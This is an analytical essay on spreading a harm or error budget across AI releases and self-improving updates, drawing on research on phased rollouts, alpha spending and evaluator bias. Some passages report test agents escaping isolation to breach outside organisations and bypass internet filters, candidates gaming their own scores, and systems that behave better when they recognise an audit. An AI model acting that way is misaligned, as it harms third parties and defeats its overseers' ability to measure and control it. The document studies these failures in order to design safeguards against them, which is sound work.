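Suppose full use of a system brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 35% chance that the system is harmful and also causes damage of 3 in each period. The expected value of full use is 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05 per period, so a planner who cannot learn should not use the system. But if use reveals the harm and the planner can withdraw the system, the best choice is full use in the first period. The planner expects to lose 0.05 in that period and has a 65% chance of gaining 1 in the second, for an expected total of 0.60.

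If adoption is irreversible, the planner should choose a first-period level of about 46%, for an expected gain of only 0.10. Being able to learn from use also makes an optimistic planner more careful. In the same calculation with a 25% chance of harm, a planner who cannot learn would adopt fully at once, while one who can would start at 75%.

Gans argues that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, AI in schools may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may eventually give them new ways to learn. No test before release would show which effect is larger. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends many small experiments rather than a pause, while society can still limit the damage. Developers who favour iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger systems, rely on the same argument. They expect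 users to find problems that internal testers miss, and would rather find those problems in a weak system.

"Early but small" works best for common harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 uses. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million uses, the developer needs about 30 million, which is no longer a small experiment. If the harm is a catastrophe, the budget is meant to prevent even one occurrence. Developers can then learn from use only through near misses, and some disasters may happen without any near misses beforehand.

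### When delay adds risk

A third group of arguments favours spending early. One follows from the three-phase example. If later systems will be more dangerous relative to their benefits, a developer should use most of the harm budget on today's weaker systems.

This holds only if the later risk is optional. Suppose a developer has a total risk allowance of 1% and expects later systems to use 0.6% whatever it does, perhaps because customers or a government will insist on them. Then only 0.4% is available now, and expecting danger later is a reason to take less risk now.

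Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly that delay can itself add to the risk civilisation faces. In their basic model, the hazard depends on the level of technology. Suppose society must pass through a stage with a hazard of 1% a year. At the current pace the stage takes 20 years, and the chance of catastrophe during it is 18%. At twice the pace it takes 10 years, and the chance falls to under 10%. The yearly hazard may rise during the acceleration, because society reaches the dangerous stage sooner, even as the total risk falls. A schedule based on this model would permit a high hazard early to shorten the period of danger.

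They also expect wealth to help, because a richer society can give up more consumption for safety and has more to lose. With good policy, the hazard may rise for a while and then fall as people become willing to pay for protection.

But Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a counterexample themselves. Suppose the hazard is the technology level A multiplied by 1/(1 + t)². The second factor represents protective measures that improve over time but don't speed up when technology does. If A grows as √(1 + t), the hazards over all future time add up to 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻², about 14%. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the protective measures cannot keep up, so the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

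Trammell and Aschenbrenner separately consider transition risk, the danger of developing a new technology as opposed to having it. They let the hazard grow with the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each advance has the same risk at any speed, so speed doesn't directly change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each advance.

When both kinds of risk are present, some intermediate speed is safest. As an illustration, suppose that living with current technology carries a hazard of 1% a year, and that each advance carries a transition risk of 4% multiplied by the speed v, in advances per year. The total for each advance is then

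1%/v + 4% × v

This comes to 5% at one advance a year, 4% at one every two years and 5% again at one every four years, and it grows without limit as development approaches a standstill. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their argument is therefore stronger against stopping than against slowing down.

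### The facts that would settle the timing

Much of this disagreement is about what makes AI safer. If research improves safety regardless of how much AI is used, waiting lowers the risk. If people learn to make AI safer mainly from mistakes in use, waiting achieves little. If more advanced technology provides protection, such as AI that finds and repairs security flaws, waiting also delays that protection.

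All three probably happen, but for different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon without releasing it widely, but it can't easily test what ten years of AI tutors will do to children's motivation. Using one schedule for both harms would be a mistake. A developer could back-load the budget for catastrophic misuse and rely on testing, while spending some of the budget for recoverable social harms early, in trials small enough to reverse.

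Reversibility matters nearly as much. In the example based on Gans's model, losing the ability to withdraw a system reduced its expected value from 0.60 to 0.10. The model therefore provides a much stronger case for early use of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers than for early publication of its weights.

Waiting is also useful only if it reduces the risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster always lowers the probability of one. However, a year in which nobody does safety research or uses the system should lower it very little. If one company waits while its rivals do not, it keeps more of its own risk budget, but the public may face much the same danger.

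My reading of these arguments would be easier to test if we knew how fast the hazard of a given kind of model falls during research and during limited use. Nobody seems to have good figures for either rate, which is a reason to stay fairly close to an equal split.

### Phased releases with a loss budget

Software companies already spend risk in stages when they release an update to a few users first. Apple's App Store, for instance, offers a fixed schedule that spreads an update over seven days. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage from a risk budget.

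The budget in their method is an amount of loss, measured as the difference between how users do with the new version and how they would have done with the old one. The company sets the largest total loss it will accept and the largest probability δ of exceeding it. It then gives each stage a share of δ, called a tolerance, using the same arithmetic as for a harm budget divided among periods. With a δ of 5% and ten equal stages, each tolerance is about 0.51%.

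Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate the average effect of the update and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then finds the largest number of new users, up to half of the users available, who can get the update while the probability of overspending stays within the stage's tolerance. If no number qualifies, nobody new gets the update at that stage. Li and colleagues reduce the search to a quadratic equation, so the company doesn't have to simulate rare disasters.

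Suppose a company has a loss budget of 500 units and a tolerance of 0.5% for the first stage, and expects the new version to cause an average loss of 1 unit per user. If the uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 0.5, and losses vary between users as much as in the paper's simulations, the algorithm allows about 200 users. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it allows about 290. The company can therefore release to more users on the same budget when it is more certain about the average loss, even if the loss it expects is the same.

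The company can also hold back some of the budget. Li and colleagues simulated a feature that began by harming users and improved at each of ten stages. In one version, the company reserved a fifth of its loss budget until after the fifth stage. In another, it set the tolerance at 0.01% for each of the first five stages and 0.19% for each of the last five. Both reached a wide release faster than schedules without a reserve, because more of the budget was left when the feature became beneficial. They also examined a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from group statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had set no explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched one that the algorithm produced with a reserve.

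In four of five simulated set-ups, each run 5,000 times, losses exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time, against a tolerance of 5%. In the fifth, the update became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the limit. The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it admits too many users when harm is increasing. This is a serious weakness for AI, because people may find more dangerous uses for a system the longer they have it.

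The method suits losses that a company can measure after each stage and tolerate, such as wrong answers to customers. It cannot limit the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe does not produce a series of small losses from which to estimate the next one. The idea of a reserve still applies by analogy.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a simpler sequence. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a sandbox test, the regulator uses the results to choose between public release and withdrawal. They argue that a tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each one believes. The proposal does not keep a running total of risk across algorithms,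 so a regulator who wanted to limit their combined risk would have to add a budget.

### Risk before release

Several incidents in 2026 show that the harm budget should start before a phased release reaches its first outside users.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

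Later that July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Training carries a similar risk. During a training run in September, an OpenAI agent got past the filter restricting its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

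These incidents show that the hazard before release is not zero, though none of them was a catastrophe. They don't provide a probability of harm per test, because nobody has published a count of comparable tests that went well. They also weaken the case for waiting. In the economic models, learning in the laboratory takes only time, but testing an agent that can attack other computers also uses some of the harm budget.

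Suppose a developer starts counting risk against a 1% harm budget at launch, after training and testing that carried a 0.3% risk of serious harm. The total risk is then about 1.3%, which exceeds the limit, but the developer's records don't show it. The count should start when a model first gets tools or network access that could let it affect the outside world, which may be during training.

The error budget for approvals doesn't have this problem, because only tests that could lead to an approval use it. But the first important decision may be whether to let a model use tools in training, or to let employees use the model, months before anyone considers a public release. If the developer wants the error budget to cover those approvals too, each needs its own test and its own share of alpha.

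## Charging each AI update to one budget

A developer who tests each AI update separately before approving it needs to keep all the tests within one error budget. The updates may be retrained models, edited prompts or new sets of tools, and the budget has to hold however many are tested and whatever the developer learns from the tests. Wu and colleagues set out a procedure for this, and several groups have tried variants of it on real or simulated software, with mixed results.

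### The procedure

For each candidate, the developer takes these steps in order:

1. Freeze the candidate. Fix the version to compare it with, the scoring rule, the source of the test data and the test itself.
2. Reserve the candidate's share of the budget, αₖ, by recording it under a new number k before anyone sees a result.
3. Test the candidate on fresh data, which played no part in designing or choosing it.
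4. Install the candidate if it passes. Otherwise keep the old version.
5. Record the result and the charge, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off halfway.

The developer can screen dozens of ideas on development data and open an official test only for the most promising one. The screening uses no alpha because it cannot lead to an approval by itself. If two candidates go to official testing, each needs its own share of the alpha budget unless a joint test covers both.

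Reserving the share before the test starts prevents a simple kind of cheating, which can also happen by accident. Suppose a server crashes during a test, after the developer has seen some discouraging results. If a restart also resets the count, the developer gets two attempts but uses only one share of the budget.

The developer also has to be clear about whether it is using a test to approve a trained model or the procedure that trained it, a distinction Wu and colleagues draw. Testing a model on thousands of new examples gives good evidence about that model, but running the same training again may produce a worse one. A developer who wants to approve nightly retraining in advance would have to test many separate training runs, and each run would count as only one observation.

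The candidate must have no access to the scoring code or the record of charges, because a candidate that can edit its own score can pass any test.

### Why the total holds

Let Hₖ be the event that candidate k is unsafe, and Aₖ the event that it passes. A wrong approval happens when both occur. The history before test k includes every earlier result, the candidate itself and its share αₖ. A test is valid if, whatever the history, an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most αₖ. Then

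P(Hₖ and Aₖ) = E[1(Hₖ) × P(Aₖ | history)] ≤ E[1(Hₖ) × αₖ] ≤ E[αₖ]

Here E is the average over all possible histories, and 1(Hₖ) is 1 if the candidate is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The union bound adds up the tests:

P(at least one wrong approval) ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ

where δ is the total budget. The developer may design the fifth candidate in response to the failure of the fourth, and may even choose α₅ in the light of earlier results, because both are settled before the fifth test begins. The shares must add up to no more than δ on every path the project could take.

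That last condition is easy to get wrong. Biswa Sengupta points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that the shares in one natural-looking open-ended schedule, δ/(2k ln²(k + 1)), add up to 1.69 times the budget.

Wu and colleagues use a different null hypothesis, that the candidate is no better than the current version, and the same proof works. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update is a real improvement, so performance on the chosen measure never falls. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, extend this to the size of the improvement. They study agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. If each accepted update has a guaranteed minimum gain, the total improvement is at least the sum of those minimums, with the same kind of limit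 on the overall probability of error. After accepting an update, the developer has to take new measurements, because the old ones describe the previous version.

A developer who rejects every candidate satisfies all of these guarantees. Whether a budget allows any progress depends on how much evidence each test requires.

### What the evidence costs

Suppose the safety standard is a failure rate below p, and the candidate must complete n trials without a failure. A candidate with a failure rate of exactly p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to αₖ gives

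n ≈ ln(1/αₖ) / p

The table uses a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 and gives test k a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The last column is for a good candidate, which fails once in 100,000 trials.

| Test | αₖ | Trials without a failure | Chance that the good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test, no schedule | 0.05 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1st | 0.025 | 37,000 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.05/110 | 77,000 | 46% |
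| 100th | 0.05/10,100 | 122,000 | 29% |

The number of trials depends far more on the safety limit than on the schedule. The hundredth test needs about 3.3 times as many trials as the first, but making the limit ten times stricter means every test needs ten times as many. If each trial is an hour of work by an AI agent, the trials in the tenth test add up to nearly nine years of running time, so the developer would have to run thousands of them in parallel.

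Allowing one failure in the tenth test raises the number of trials from 77,000 to about 101,000. The good candidate's chance of passing then rises from 46% to 73%.

Testing for improvement has a different cost, which depends on the size of the gain. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired comparisons that is always enough when each score lies between 0 and 1:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

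Here μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. To detect a gain of one percentage point with 90% probability, this formula requires about 211,000 comparisons at an alpha of 0.05 and 368,000 at the tenth test's share. Halving the gain quadruples these numbers. A better test may need fewer comparisons.

Gains usually get smaller as a system gets better, so an agent that keeps improving needs more testing with each update. Cai and colleagues find that some testing rules can't approve any update once the agent solves nearly all its tasks. Their basic rule allows a candidate's performance to change a little on tasks that the current agent already solves, and counts the whole allowance as a possible loss. Suppose the allowance averages two percentage points and the agent solves 95% of its tasks. A candidate must then gain more than 1.9 points on the failed tasks, out of a possible 5.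 If the agent already solves 99%, the candidate must gain more than 1.98 points out of a possible 1, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues also give a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses, which can approve improvements after the basic rule no longer can.

### What it costs to reuse test data

Fresh data for every test is often the largest expense. In the example with a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first ten tests need about 626,000 trials in total. A developer will want to reuse one set of test tasks for all ten, but later candidates may then succeed because they suit those tasks.

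Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, calculate how much of the error budget such reuse consumes. Under their method, REUSE, the developer may learn only whether a candidate passed, not its scores or which tasks it failed. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of passes and failures. For any given sequence, the next candidate would be the same whatever the test set contained, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. Nobody knows beforehand which sequence will occur, so the budget has to cover them all.

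Before the tenth test, for example, there are 84 ways for three of the nine earlier candidates to have passed. REUSE divides the tenth test's share among these sequences and also among the possible numbers of passes. With a total of 0.05 and one candidate per round, the tenth candidate after three passes gets an alpha of

0.05 / (110 × 20 × 84) ≈ 0.00000027

In the test with no failures allowed, this requires about 151,000 trials, roughly twice the 77,000 needed with fresh data. But a single set of about 163,000 trials would be enough for all ten tests, however many candidates had passed, so the developer needs nearly three quarters fewer trials in total.

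REUSE was tested on a program that predicts types of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every change was judged on the same test set. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. However, REUSE works only if the developer never sees the failed tasks. This is a serious drawback for safety tests, because the failed tasks are often the most useful thing a developer learns from a test.

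### Bio-creep in medical software

The problem of approving a long series of updates arose early in medicine. In 2019, the FDA suggested in a discussion paper that companies could update approved AI software under a plan set in advance, without a new review each time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what approval rule such a plan should contain.

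Their software decides whether a patient has a condition. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it improves one of these and doesn't worsen the other by more than a set margin. The margin allows useful updates that make one measure slightly worse. Drug regulators use similar margins in noninferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one.

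Updates that are each acceptable on their own can together make software substantially worse. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates in this alternating pattern, the software is 5 points worse on both. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

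Bio-creep can happen without any statistical error. Every approval in this example is correct by the rule, so a smaller alpha would not prevent bio-creep. The developer has to change the definition of a wrong approval instead. Feng and colleagues count an approval as wrong if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version.

They then simulated several policies, 50 times in each setting. Two simple policies test each candidate at an alpha of 0.05, one against the current version and the other against the original. Their budget policy tests each candidate against every approved version, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the candidate's full alpha, because a candidate is wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most alpha.

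The policy can test a candidate update several times as patient data come in, using a Pocock-type spending function from clinical trials to divide the candidate's alpha among those looks. A separate budget covers the whole series of candidates, and the union bound limits their total error probability.

The table gives results from three of the simulations. "Wrong approvals" is the highest average number in any window of 15 time steps.

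| Policy | Slowly worsening candidates: wrong approvals | Final sensitivity | Candidates that rise and fall in quality: wrong approvals | Final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 15 | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Test against current version | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
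| Test against original | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.3 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Budget | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

Each simple policy fails in one setting. Testing against the current version permits bio-creep, and sensitivity falls by about 7 points. Testing against the original prevents most of that, but once the software has improved, it allows an update that is much worse than the current version if the update still beats the original. The budget policy avoids both problems. It is slower when every candidate is a large improvement, but its final sensitivity in that setting (0.801) was close to that of blind approval (0.803).

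The budget in these simulations was generous. The policy allowed an expected 0.2 wrong approvals per window, and the alpha used by a test became available again once the test left the window. Over the 200 time steps of the first simulation, the guarantee would have permitted an expected two or three wrong approvals. The observed zeros are much better than that, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a problem that affects up to about 6% of runs.

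The policy also relies on the relative performance of versions staying the same over time. Feng and colleagues simulated candidates that were worse on average than the current version but better at certain times. The budget policy approved some of them, and final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that was never updated.

### Testing a system that improves itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Most learning systems cannot produce such proofs, so Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget.

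Their test works like a bet. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, at each task, bets a fraction of it that the candidate will beat the current version. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ to at most αₖ. The developer can therefore check the stake several times and accept the candidate if the stake has reached 1/αₖ. If the developer bets one fifth of the stake each time, a win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. At an alpha of 0.05, the stake must reach 20, which takes at least 17 wins. At the tenth test's share, 0.05/110, it must reach 2,200, which takes at least 43 wins.

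The September 2026 version of the work includes an experiment with a program that approximates integrals. The program has seven settings, which differ in how finely they divide the curve, and its score is the share of 36 problems it solves within a tolerance. Each of 40 rounds includes a random proposal to change the setting. Every policy that considers updates first screens the proposal on eight tasks. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs with a tolerance of 0.001.

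| Policy | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 0.05 | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under a total budget of 0.05 | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The budget eliminated the observed wrong acceptances and slightly improved the final result, but it required 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Testing every proposal at 0.05, with no budget, did just as well with fewer evaluations. The gains here came from using a proper test, and dividing its alpha among the rounds only added evaluations. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even screening alone made no wrong acceptances, and all three updating policies reached the same score.

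In the synthetic runs, nearly all the errors the budget prevented were harmless, and it also blocked useful updates. When the strongest available improvements were large, it accepted an average of 5.03 useful updates per run, compared with 5.36 for tests at 0.05, and final utility was 1.25 instead of 1.30. When the improvements were small, it accepted 0.32 instead of 1.30, and final utility was 0.031 instead of 0.121. Wu and colleagues attribute some of this loss to their test, whose bet of one fifth is too large for small improvements. However, with the tenth test's share of the budget, even the best possible test with 512 observations would detect such an improvement only 14.6% of the time.

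Based on these experiments, a developer has little reason to use a budget when useless updates do no harm and harmful ones are easy to detect. An update that looks useless on average may still carry a rare danger, but the test would not measure that danger with or without a budget.

Wu and colleagues tested the procedure in one full learning run, using a neural network that classifies images. They trained three continuations of the current model, chose the one with the best development score, and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the current model was right on 954, so the candidate easily passed at an alpha of 0.025. The next candidate had a slightly better development score than its parent, but it failed its official test, where only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the parent was right on 405.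 The two tests together used two thirds of the budget.

Each official test took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours for all the training. Gathering evidence therefore takes little computing when a developer can score a system automatically against thousands of labelled images. But the guarantee covers accuracy on that pool of images, and the run does not show how the model performs on images from elsewhere.

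### Budgeting with simulated data

Sun and colleagues avoid the shortage of fresh data by simulating data. Their method, continual validation, tests AI systems that analyse experiments and decide whether to reject a null hypothesis. A statistician can simulate any number of studies in which the null is true and count how often the AI wrongly rejects it. For example, the simulated drug could fall just outside the limits for equivalence.

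Before each test, the developer freezes the updated system and simulates new studies under a range of scenarios, which differ in sample size, dropout and other conditions. From the number of false positives in each scenario, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the system's error rate. The update passes only if every bound is at most 0.0452. Under the lifetime risk of 0.005, the method sets aside 0.001 for errors in validating the standard analysis that serves as a reference. Update r then gets

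0.004 × 6 / (π²r²)

This is about 0.0024 for the first update and 0.000024 for the tenth. The method doesn't have to divide these amounts among the scenarios, because a version that is bad in any scenario has to pass that scenario's test by luck, and the chance of that is already within the limit. Later updates need more evidence, but a computer can feasibly generate it. If a version's true error rate is 0.01 below the validation level, the paper's formula requires about 24,000 simulated studies per scenario at the first update and 41,000 at the tenth, assuming a few dozen scenarios and a 90% chance of passing.

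Sun and colleagues tried the method on two AI analysts. One decided whether drug products were equivalent, and the other decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. In each of 20 runs, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed changes to each analyst over ten rounds. Without validation, error rates reached 0.098 for the drug analyst and 0.183 for the product analyst, against a target of 0.05. With continual validation, they were at most 0.045 and 0.044. The validated analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power of a reference policy that used accurate estimates of each version's error rate and accepted only valid improvements.

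A separate policy accepted any update that demonstrably increased power. For the product analyst, this did worse than no validation, with an error rate of up to 0.817. An analyst can increase its power by rejecting the null more often, so a test that checks only for improvement can approve updates that cause more false rejections. Developers risk a similar problem if their budget covers "no improvement" when their main concern is safety.

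One proposed update checked the shopping data every day, which raised the error rate to 0.17. After continual validation rejected this update, the language model proposed allowing an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusting the final threshold to compensate. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary takes the same general approach.

A fixed benchmark, which reused the same simulated studies, let through a version with an error rate above 0.05 in 20% of the drug runs. For the product analyst, it let through no such version and kept 98% of the reference power, slightly more than continual validation did, because its fixed scenarios happened to include the ones in which the bad updates failed.

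The guarantee for continual validation also covers only the scenarios it simulates. On 690 other scenarios for the drug analyst, error rates stayed at or below 0.05 in at least 666 and reached 0.058 in the worst. That is reassuring, but these researchers had the unusual advantage of knowing from statistical theory and published studies what data under a true null should look like. A developer testing whether an AI agent will help with a cyberattack has no comparable way to generate all the situations in which the agent might do so.

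### Updates that change the data

An update can also change the tasks a system receives. Suppose a developer improves a customer-service model, and users respond by asking it harder questions. A fair comparison on last month's questions may then be a poor predictor of how the new version will perform next month.

Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* proposes a correction for this. The old and new versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, and the method calculates a lower confidence bound on the average gain, using the update's share of the error budget. It then subtracts a penalty:

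corrected gain = lower bound on the gain − ε × W₁

W₁ measures how far the update moved the scores. When the two sets have the same number of scores, it is the average gap between them after sorting each from lowest to highest. The number ε represents how strongly a change in the agent alters the data it will receive. If the lower bound is 0.04 and W₁ is 0.10, the corrected gain is 0.01 when ε is 0.3 and −0.01 when ε is 0.5. The developer installs the update if the corrected gain is above a threshold, which may be slightly below zero.

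The penalty also applies to real improvements, because they change the scores too. The average gain cannot exceed W₁, so if ε is 1 or more, the corrected gain cannot be positive and an agent with a threshold of zero would hardly ever change. Setting the threshold below zero, however, permits small losses relative to the current version, which is how bio-creep begins.

The union bound still works when updates change the data. Sengupta does not prove that each test is valid for the data the agent will meet after the change. That validity depends on ε, which the developer has to assume because there is no known way to estimate it reliably while the agent is running.

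The experiments do not settle the question either. Sengupta tested the whole system on 52 software problems but switched this method off in the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for everything else. In the one run that used it alone, the agent solved 36 problems, more than in any other configuration. The method had accepted no updates, so Sengupta attributes this score to chance.

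## When the figure charged to the budget is wrong

A budget can add up correctly even if every charge to it is too small. Suppose a developer divides an alpha of 0.05 equally among twenty models, so each must complete 597 tasks without a failure to meet a limit of 1 in 100. If the program that scores the tasks misses half the failures, a model that fails on 1 task in 100 appears to fail on 1 in 200, so it passes with probability 0.995^597, or about 0.05. If all twenty models are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, the same as if the developer had tested each one at 0.05 with no budget.

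In a test that allows no failures, hiding a share h of them raises the true alpha from α to about α^(1 − h). The relative increase is largest for small allotments. With half of the failures hidden, an alpha of 0.05 becomes 0.22, about four times as large, while an alpha of 0.000025 becomes 0.005, 200 times as large. An open-ended schedule can then fail to limit the total alpha. Under the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule, the allotments shrink roughly as 1/k², but with half of the failures hidden, the true alphas shrink only as 1/k, so their sum grows without limit.

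### Biased evaluators

Developers often use a language model to score another model's answers, because human graders are slow. An update that makes answers longer or more confident may then score higher without being better. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Subodh Lonkar proposes measuring this bias separately for each candidate update.

The developer first chooses a trusted reference, such as human graders who don't know which version wrote an answer. The usual evaluator compares the candidate with the current version on one set of fresh tasks. On a second fresh set, the calibration sample, both the evaluator and the reference make the comparison, and the average difference between them estimates the evaluator's bias in favour of the candidate. The method then calculates

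lower bound on the true gain = lower bound on the measured gain − upper bound on the bias

Either bound can be wrong by chance, so each gets half of the candidate's share of the error budget. Each candidate needs its own calibration sample because an update can change the style of the answers, which can change the evaluator's bias.

Lonkar tried the method on simulated scores, with no real agent involved. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, and each candidate was equally likely to bring a true gain of 0.25 or a loss of 0.10. To pass, a candidate had to show a gain of at least 0.05. When the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25, the harmful ones appeared to gain 0.15. Without calibration, the developer accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would have no harmful candidates by chance, so the uncalibrated rule probably accepted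 a harmful candidate in every campaign that had one. Increasing the sample from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 made no difference, because it made the estimate of the biased score more precise without removing the bias.

With calibration, the developer accepted no harmful candidates. But with 5,000 comparisons in each sample, the calibrated rule rejected between a quarter and half of the good ones. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, the first candidate needs about 17,000 ordinary comparisons and 68,000 calibration comparisons for each measure of performance. At five minutes per comparison, the calibration alone would take human graders about 5,600 hours. The formula assumes the worst case, so a more efficient method might need far fewer comparisons.

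Calibration fails if its tasks don't represent the test tasks. In another simulation, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 on the test tasks but only 0.05 on the calibration tasks, and the calibrated rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The human grades used as the reference can also be wrong. If both the evaluator and the human graders overlook a subtle security flaw, they will agree, and the estimated bias will be zero.

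### Systems that recognise an audit

An accurate evaluator can still produce the wrong figure if the system behaves better when it is being tested. John deVadoss models this in *Conformance as a Distribution*. Suppose a system fails on a share p of real cases. It recognises a share d of the audit cases, and on those its failure rate is lower by a fraction ε. The audit then shows a failure rate of

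p(1 − dε)

In his example, the failure limit is 5%, and an auditor certifies the system if it fails on at most 11 of 400 cases. A system that fails on 6% of real cases fails on 24 of the 400 on average and has a 0.2% chance of certification. If it recognises every audit case and ε is 0.6, its apparent failure rate is 2.4%, or about 10 failures in 400. The table gives the chance of false certification.

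| Failure rate in real use | No audit cases recognised | Half recognised | All recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

A larger audit can make the problem worse. When the system in the first row recognises half of the cases, its apparent failure rate is 4.2%, below the limit, so an audit of 40,000 cases would certify it almost every time.

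These figures are calculations, but real agents react to signs of oversight. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent under a gate that checks each command for risk. When they mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, significantly more than they had predicted from runs without the announcement. When they left the gate unannounced, the results were compatible with the prediction. The announcement made the earlier records a poor guide to the agent's behavior, although it did not make the agent look safer in this case.

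A developer could detect a recognised audit by comparing the failure rate in the audit with the rate on similar cases in real use. DeVadoss proposes combining the two by auditing a secret sample of real cases:

1. Before the first case arrives, the auditor randomly selects which of the coming cases to check.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the selection but makes it impossible to change later.
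3. The system handles all the cases as usual.
4. An independent judge decides whether the system failed on the selected cases, and the auditor then reveals the selection.

The system cannot tell which cases are in the sample, so it fails on them at the same rate as on the rest. In the example, the chance of falsely certifying the system with a 6% failure rate stays at 0.2% however well that system recognises ordinary tests. The sample also provides a check on the auditor. If the auditor states a failure rate r and is penalised based on the squared difference between r and each outcome, the expected penalty is lowest when r is the true rate.

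The method requires outcomes that someone can judge afterwards, without the system detecting the audit while it works. The judge must be independent, because a developer who controls the judging can hide failures. More fundamentally, the system must already be in use, so the failures being counted affect real people. Secret audits therefore suit a limited release where errors are recoverable, but they cannot replace the tests that come before it.

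### Tests unlike real use

A developer can also get a misleadingly low figure by testing on easy cases. DeVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight kinds of task each and let the developer declare how common each kind would be. In the 421 deployments that actually exceeded the failure limit, an honest declaration led to certification 0.2% of the time, and the most profitable declaration 46% of the time. He then fined the developer according to the gap between the declared mix of tasks and the mix that arrived. A large enough fine brought false certifications back to about 0.2%, but a regulator would need to see the real traffic to impose it.

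An average can also hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. Suppose the system fails on 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the traffic, and on 2% of all other cases. An auditor who checks 400 cases would certify the system 85% of the time, although this group's failure rate is three times the limit. The auditor would need a random sample of about 31,200 cases from all traffic to have a good chance of certifying a group of this size separately, even if its failure rate were acceptable.

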